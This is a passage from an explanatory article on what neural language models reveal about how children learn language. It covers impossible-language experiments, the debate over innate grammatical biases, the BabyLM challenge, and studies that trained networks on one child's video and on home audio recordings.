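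It is unclear which languages count as impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini's ranking from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because there is no theory of how many rules a language must break to rank higher. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose a different use for the test. Researchers would find which network designs best separate clear cases of possible and impossible languages, then use the differences between designs to form hypotheses about people. For example, transformers can look back over long passages perfectly, which people can't, so limiting this memory might make a network prefer more human-like languages.

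### Soft preferences or hard limits

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), an article that prompted 25 commentaries, describes an older argument in linguistics that children must be able to consider only a few grammars, because a learner who could consider any grammar would never settle on the right one. The same limits would explain why languages resemble one another. Large neural networks undermine the first part of this argument. They can represent an enormous range of patterns, most of them nothing like language, and still generalise well because they have soft preferences, like Wilson's penalised polynomial. Futrell and Mahowald say that innate limits on grammar are still possible but no longer necessary.

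They discuss two such preferences in transformers that seem to match human language. One is for information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. For example, boxes are often brown, so "big brown box" sounds better than "brown big box". Many of Kallini's altered languages separate words that belong together, which would explain why the network learned them poorly. The other preference is against rules whose result flips with any small change, such as a rule that depends on whether a word contains an odd or even number of some sound. Transformers can represent such rules but rarely learn them in training, and human languages seem to avoid them. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) offers some support, as GPT-2 had about twice the loss on a language with an odd-or-even rule for negation as on natural language. But it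 did even worse on reversed sentences, which don't involve such a rule, and the study trained only one network on each language.

The critics' strongest evidence is the amount of text that networks need. Bowers and Mitchell argue that children learn quickly because they have innate biases, and that networks need far more language because they don't. They think McCoy and Griffiths' distilled prior did little to close this gap. Futrell and Mahowald concede that networks learn from far more language than children do, and that a version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument therefore survives. But they deny that grammatical structure is known to be what networks lack. Researchers have built it into networks in many ways and found only modest improvements, and no theory of innate grammar has produced a system that learns a language as well as networks do. The small gains from adding trees in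 the 2026 assessment fit that reply, but they don't rule out that a different way of building in grammar would work better.

Among the other commentators, Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz argued that the contrast between soft and hard constraints is confused, because every learner, however flexible, can consider only a fixed set of hypotheses. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, agree but reply that this is uninformative because it is true of any learner. Researchers were surprised by how little those outer limits matter in large networks compared with the networks' preferences among the hypotheses within them. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, object that formal theories explain both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than the models do. By contrast, Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned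 to use language*, thinks that linguists may have to give up some long-held ideas about how to test for knowledge of language.

In the commentary *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), McCoy takes a position between them and argues that language models and theories of formal grammar may be compatible, because a network could learn the structures that linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and say it would be a striking victory for those theories. But they think the models' success already favours the rival view, in which grammar emerges from patterns of use.

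In the reply, Futrell and Mahowald also clarify that their view allows for innate biases, even ones specific to language. They reject only the assumption that such biases must be narrow and absolute. Their disagreement with Chomsky is therefore smaller than the titles suggest, but the two views lead to different predictions. If children have a hard limit, no amount of evidence could teach them a linear rule for questions in the ordinary way. If they have a soft preference, they could learn that rule, but would need more evidence for it than for the structural one.

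There is little evidence on whether humans can learn impossible languages. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. That seems to count against a strict limit on what people can learn, but other work suggests that the brain's language areas become less active when people process impossible structures, so the adults may have been solving a puzzle instead of learning a language. Children would be a better test, but as Kallini and Potts point out, raising a child on nothing but an impossible language would be deeply unethical.

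## How much can a network learn from a child's amount of experience?

Critics and defenders of neural networks agree that networks need far more language than children do. They disagree about how much of the gap comes from children's innate biases, how much from everything else children experience, and how much from inefficient training. One way to find out is to train a network on child-scale data, roughly the amount of language or experience a child receives, and see what it learns.

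### How many words does a child hear?

A common estimate of how many words children hear is based on a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, who measured the speech around young children using automatic analysis of day-long recordings. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use the study in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* to estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they round up to 100 million.

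Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Tokens are shorter than words on average, but a child who heard 7 million words a year would still need about 200,000 years to hear that much language. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, was trained on more than 3 billion words, which would take the same child over 400 years to hear.

Estimates of how much speech children hear vary partly because researchers count different speech. Gilkerson's figure includes everything said around the child, whether or not it was addressed to the child. Speech addressed to children is less than this, and Warstadt and colleagues cite evidence that it can differ tenfold or more between cultures and social groups. Some figures are also totals rather than yearly rates. Michael Frank, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*,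 says that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. Gilkerson's range gives 6 to 21 million by the age of three, which overlaps with Frank's estimate but is lower.

Families also differ in how much speech surrounds their children. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded the homes of eight American children for between 495 and 990 days and transcribed 6 to 27 million words spoken near each child. The largest total works out to about 10 million words a year or more, and the smallest to less than 4.5 million, not counting speech outside the home.

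This makes little difference to a comparison with trillions of words, but it matters to anyone who wants to train a network on what a child hears, because 10 million words could be one year's worth of speech or five.

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. One track allows 10 million words, which the organisers equate with a child's language input in the first two to five years of life, and another allows 100 million. In the first year, the organisers supplied all the text for both tracks, and about 56 per cent of it was transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles alone made up 31 per cent. Speech to children made up only 5 per cent, because fewer than 10 million transcribed words of it existed.

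Half of the 2023 score measured how often a model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Another 30 per cent came from tests of understanding, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, for which the models received extra training. The remaining 20 per cent came from a test of inductive bias. In one part of it, a model learns to label sentences from examples such as "The big dog barked" (yes) and "A dog barked" (no). The rules "contains an adjective" and "contains the word 'the'" both fit these examples. The model then labels "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked", and its answers show which rule it learned. A score of 1 means that it always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always followed the superficial one.

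| Model | Training text | Correct on sentence pairs | Inductive bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline | 10 million words | 63% | 0.10 |
| Winner, 2023 | 10 million words | 80% | 0.29 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 0.13 |
| Winner, 2023 | 100 million words | 85% | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 0.26 |

Trained on 100 million words, the winner slightly outscored Llama 2 overall, by 0.74 to 0.71, and came within about three percentage points of people on the sentence pairs. Its inductive bias score is more surprising, because earlier work had found that similar networks needed more than a billion words before they preferred grammatical rules at all. A better design and training method can therefore greatly reduce the amount of text a network needs.

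But choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than talking, so a model can do well on that test even if it can't produce sensible text. Frank, for example, calls GPT-2 trained on 30 million words a "nonsense generator".

### What won, and how child-like it was

The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, is a BERT-type model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. It also lets each layer of the network draw on all the layers before it. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined predicting hidden words with ordinary next-word prediction. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the winners of both tracks in 2025 used the same design but hid easily predicted words less often. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces that the 2026 round keeps both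 tracks and adds one in English, Dutch and Chinese.

These are good engineering ideas, but they don't resemble how children learn. A child hears words in order and can't use the end of a sentence to guess its beginning while the sentence is still being spoken. Models that only fill gaps are also poorly suited to producing sentences, and Bazin and colleagues think any model of human language should be able to produce them.

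Repetition is a bigger problem. A network that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion words, or more than 140 years of listening at 7 million words a year. The organisers set no limit on passes in the first two rounds, reasoning that people also revisit their memories, and later capped them at ten. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating memory as equivalent to rereading the whole text. The training text also became less like what children hear. Only about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's text was speech to children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category used none. In Wilcox (2025), the organisers conclude that models can learn robust generalisations from a human amount of text, but not yet by humanlike mechanisms.

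### Ordering, images and interaction

Many entrants tried to copy some aspect of childhood. The most popular idea was a curriculum, which presents easy text before hard text, because adults speak more simply to younger children. Entrants ordered sentences by length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical structure, but found no consistent benefit. One team tested many such strategies in 2023 and reported few improvements.

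Orderings that follow the model's own progress have worked better. One method arranges the text by how much each piece affects the model's predictions early in training. This can considerably change what a model learns, though its inventors concede that it may be psychologically implausible, since no parent could choose sentences that way. In 2023, a simpler ordering won a third track that allowed extra material other than text. The winning entry kept passages from the same source together and shuffled only the order of the sources. It had the highest inductive bias score of any leading entry, 0.58, and the result resembles Russin and colleagues' finding that people learn simple rules better from examples in blocks.

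Entrants in that third track could add pictures, sound or other data, but their models tended to score lower than those trained on 10 million words of text alone. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that current designs are bad at combining different kinds of input. The organisers supplied a collection of pictures and text the following year, but *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that using images well remained difficult. It also found that scores rose with the amount of computation, which is another reason not to treat the rankings as a test of ideas about how children learn.

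Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) announced a track for 2025 in which models learn from a teacher that adapts the material to the learner, which is closer to what a parent does. However, the teacher is a larger language model, so the learner may benefit indirectly from far more text than any parent has read.

Doing well in BabyLM doesn't make a model more humanlike in other respects. One 2023 team found that models with higher scores were no better at predicting psycholinguists' measurements of people. Bazin and colleagues compared results from several rounds and related studies and found that child-like text had mixed effects on performance. They think this points to important differences between how networks and children compute.

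### Sixty-one hours through one child's eyes

Text alone can't show a network what a ball looks like. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on the head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said. The video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Learns Language Like a Child*.

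The network turned each video frame into one list of numbers and each utterance into another. Training moved the two lists closer together if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and further apart if they didn't. Parents often talk about things that are out of sight, so a single pairing may be misleading. But balls are in view more often when someone says "ball" than when nobody does, and over thousands of pairings this difference is enough for the network to link the word with the object.

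The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the video and asked it to pick the matching frame. It was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With pictures of single objects that did not come from the video, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent. So the network could learn many words without a built-in whole-object assumption or mutual exclusivity, but much of what it learned applied mainly to that child's surroundings. A toddler can usually extend "ball" to one in a shop, and a shape bias would help with this sort of generalisation.

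Most of these words named things a camera can see. The linguist Eva Portelance told Scientific American that children also begin to grasp verbs, structure and abstract concepts from their own experience, and that the study did not show a network doing the same. The network also struggled with "hand", a word infants learn early. Vong said in a news story reposted by Portside that this was because babies have a lot of experience with their own hands, while the network had only still images and text.

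*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) is a shared benchmark for how well models connect language and vision after training on everyday first-person video. It should make it easier to tell whether a model has learned more from a child's view of the world or only had easier pictures to label.

### A thousand days in eight homes

Sixty-one hours is a tiny fraction of what a child hears. An earlier project, Speechome, recorded three years around a single infant, but *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that only a little over 3,000 of the 140,000 hours had been transcribed. The First 1,000 Days Project recorded more homes and automated the transcription. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes 15 American homes with 17 infants, recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days.

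Raviv and colleagues, a group led by Uri Hasson at Princeton University, trained a separate network for each of eight of these children. They released the study as a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* published it that autumn, as reported by Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, a Russian news story. Each network started from random weights, with no list of speech sounds and no information about where words begin. The procedure went as follows:

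1. Software found the stretches of recording in which someone was speaking near the child, and transcribed them.
2. A speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight female voices. One, which resembled the mother's, read 30 per cent of the material.
3. One part of the network, the encoder, learned to sort this audio into 512 kinds of sound, each lasting 20 milliseconds.
4. A second part, the decoder, learned to predict the next sound from those before it.
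5. At the end of each simulated day, the network went over speech from earlier days again, with recent days more likely to come up.

The speech was in the order the family had spoken it. Each simulated day contained two hours of speech at first and eight hours from the age of 14 months.

The networks distinguished 36 to 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English after about 12 to 15 months. Raviv and colleagues tracked the networks' vocabulary using 649 words from a checklist on which parents mark what their child understands. The children understood half of these words at ages ranging from 12 to 22 months. On average, each network reached the same milestones within 22 days of its child, and the averages for individual children ranged from 15 to 56 days. The networks also learned thousands of words not on the list.

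Both the amount of speech and the replay were essential. The researchers tested this with the network of one child, whom they call Coral. After 24 simulated months, the network had learned none of the checklist words with 10 per cent of the daily speech and 80 with 30 per cent. With 70 per cent, it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all the speech. When the network received each day's speech only once, without replay, it learned very little. It needed the equivalent of 25 to 30 passes a day.

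### How much of the match did the researchers put in?

The same design worked for all eight children, but three of its settings differed from child to child. Raviv and colleagues interpret these settings as differences between the learners themselves, as opposed to differences in what they heard. They chose them by looking at the child's own vocabulary curve:

| Setting | How the researchers chose it for each child |
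|---|---|
| Replay | They tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 passes a day and kept the number that best matched the child's progress |
| Updates per hour of speech | They set it so that the network had made about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words |
| Learning rate of the decoder | They timed its rise to the age at which the child knew about half of the checklist |

The rule for updates is

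$$U = \frac{100{,}000}{H \times X}$$

where U is the number of updates per hour of speech, H is the hours of speech up to the age at which the child understood 50 words, and X is the number of passes. Suppose that the speech in a simulated day rises evenly from two hours at two months to eight hours at 14 months. A child who understood 50 words at ten months would have heard 960 hours by then, and one who got there at 14 months would have heard 1,800. With 25 passes, the first child's network makes about 4.2 updates per hour and the second child's about 2.2. The earlier talker's network learns faster because the researchers made it update almost twice as often.

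So the close match in timing mostly reflects fitting, not prediction. This is especially true of the age at which a network knows half the words, because the researchers had used that age to set its learning rate. For three of the children, the recordings ran out after 14 to 20 simulated months, and the researchers extrapolated the network's curve from there.

The results that were not fitted directly are more informative. The networks tended to start late and then catch up quickly, so they captured only part of the difference in how steeply the children's vocabularies grew. But they learned nouns in much the same order as the children, at least where there was enough training data. This could be simply because both learn frequent words first, but even then the recordings contain something that predicts which words come early. A stricter test would use the same settings for every child, so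 that only the speech each child heard could explain the differences. Another would fit the settings to a child's first year and predict the second.

### Is everyday speech sufficient?

Raviv and colleagues conclude that everyday environments provide enough structure for children to acquire language, when combined with suitable learning mechanisms. Their study gives good evidence for the narrower claim that a network with no prior knowledge of English can find its speech sounds, and the sound patterns of many of its words, in the speech of a single household. BabyLM models have an easier start because their text is already divided into words.

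The narrower claim also depends on the synthesised audio. Infants hear speech over running taps, other conversations and voices from other rooms. The transcriber had already separated the words from these background sounds, and the synthesiser pronounced them clearly in a few voices, so the network never had to pick words out of noise as infants do. Synthesis may also have made learning harder in some ways, because it removed the original speakers' natural intonation. The researchers used synthesised speech to simplify the task, and they list learning from the noisy recordings as future work.

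The network's vocabulary was also measured differently from the children's. Parents reported which words their child understood, whereas the network was credited with a word once it had confidently predicted the word's sounds in context 15 times. Because the network had only audio, it could meet this threshold for "banana" without having anything to connect the word to. The count is also cumulative, so a network that heard a word 1,500 times would reach the threshold by getting it right 1 per cent of the time. Raviv and colleagues found similar curves when they varied the threshold, so the exact choice matters less for the timing, but the count still doesn't measure understanding.

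Replay is the most demanding assumption. At 25 passes, a network that has reached 14 months processes eight hours of new speech and 192 hours of old speech every day. To match this in a 12-hour night, a toddler would have to replay speech at 16 times its normal speed without a break. There is evidence that the sleeping brain reactivates recent experiences, and that sleep helps infants generalise new words. But this doesn't show that infants make dozens of passes through everything they heard. The network may instead need replay because it learns much less than a child does from each hearing, which is the gap the study set out to explain.

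If children at the low end of Gilkerson's range learn to talk, as they presumably do, they learn more from each hour of speech than Coral's network does. Gilkerson's lower estimate is 2 million words a year, or about 5,500 a day, which is a little over an hour and a half of speech at the rate of continuous talk in the recorded homes. Coral's network, given about 2.6 hours a day, learned only 12 per cent of the checklist in two years. The full eight hours also exceeds the 3 to 7.5 hours of usable speech a day that the researchers obtained from the homes. Different settings might narrow the difference between the network and children.

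Like Wang and colleagues' text-only networks, these networks get no visual input, so the study doesn't address the shape bias or mutual exclusivity. The researchers also didn't test grammar, so it's still unclear from this study whether a child's input is enough to teach structural rules. They hope to extend the approach to grammar and to add gestures and facial expressions.

### What text and recordings leave out

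Even a perfect recording would give a network only the child's sensory input, not the child's actions. Caroline Rowland and colleagues argue in a review, covered by Technology Networks' *Toddlers still learn language faster than AI*, that children's advantage comes from how they learn, not how much data they have. The article suggests that AI systems might benefit from learning with other people and through several senses. Bazin and colleagues make a related point about counting words. A word on television may count for less than the same word from a parent who is also pointing at something and checking that the child is looking.

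Frank points out how much companies need to spend to reproduce something that happens in living rooms "over the course of a year". A fixed recording also can't explain why children get faster at learning words as they grow, unless the learner changes too. The kind of practice that helped Wang and colleagues' small networks could be part of the reason, but children also become better at getting people to tell them things.

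Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, puts more weight on exploration. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) tells three stories about intelligence, including the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. Gopnik has compared language models to this soup, because much of their apparent intelligence comes from the people who wrote their training text and corrected their answers. Children also learn a great deal from other people, but they can test what they learn and choose what data to collect, as a toddler does by dropping a spoon from a high chair ten times.

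Researchers can test whether this makes a difference by building learners that choose their own experience. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* that a team at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave curiosity to a virtual robot, which then learned language twice as fast. The robot also took playful detours and made grammatical mistakes like a toddler's. One simulated robot is very different from a child in a busy home, but the experiment shows that the amount of experience a learner needs can depend on whether it chooses that experience itself.
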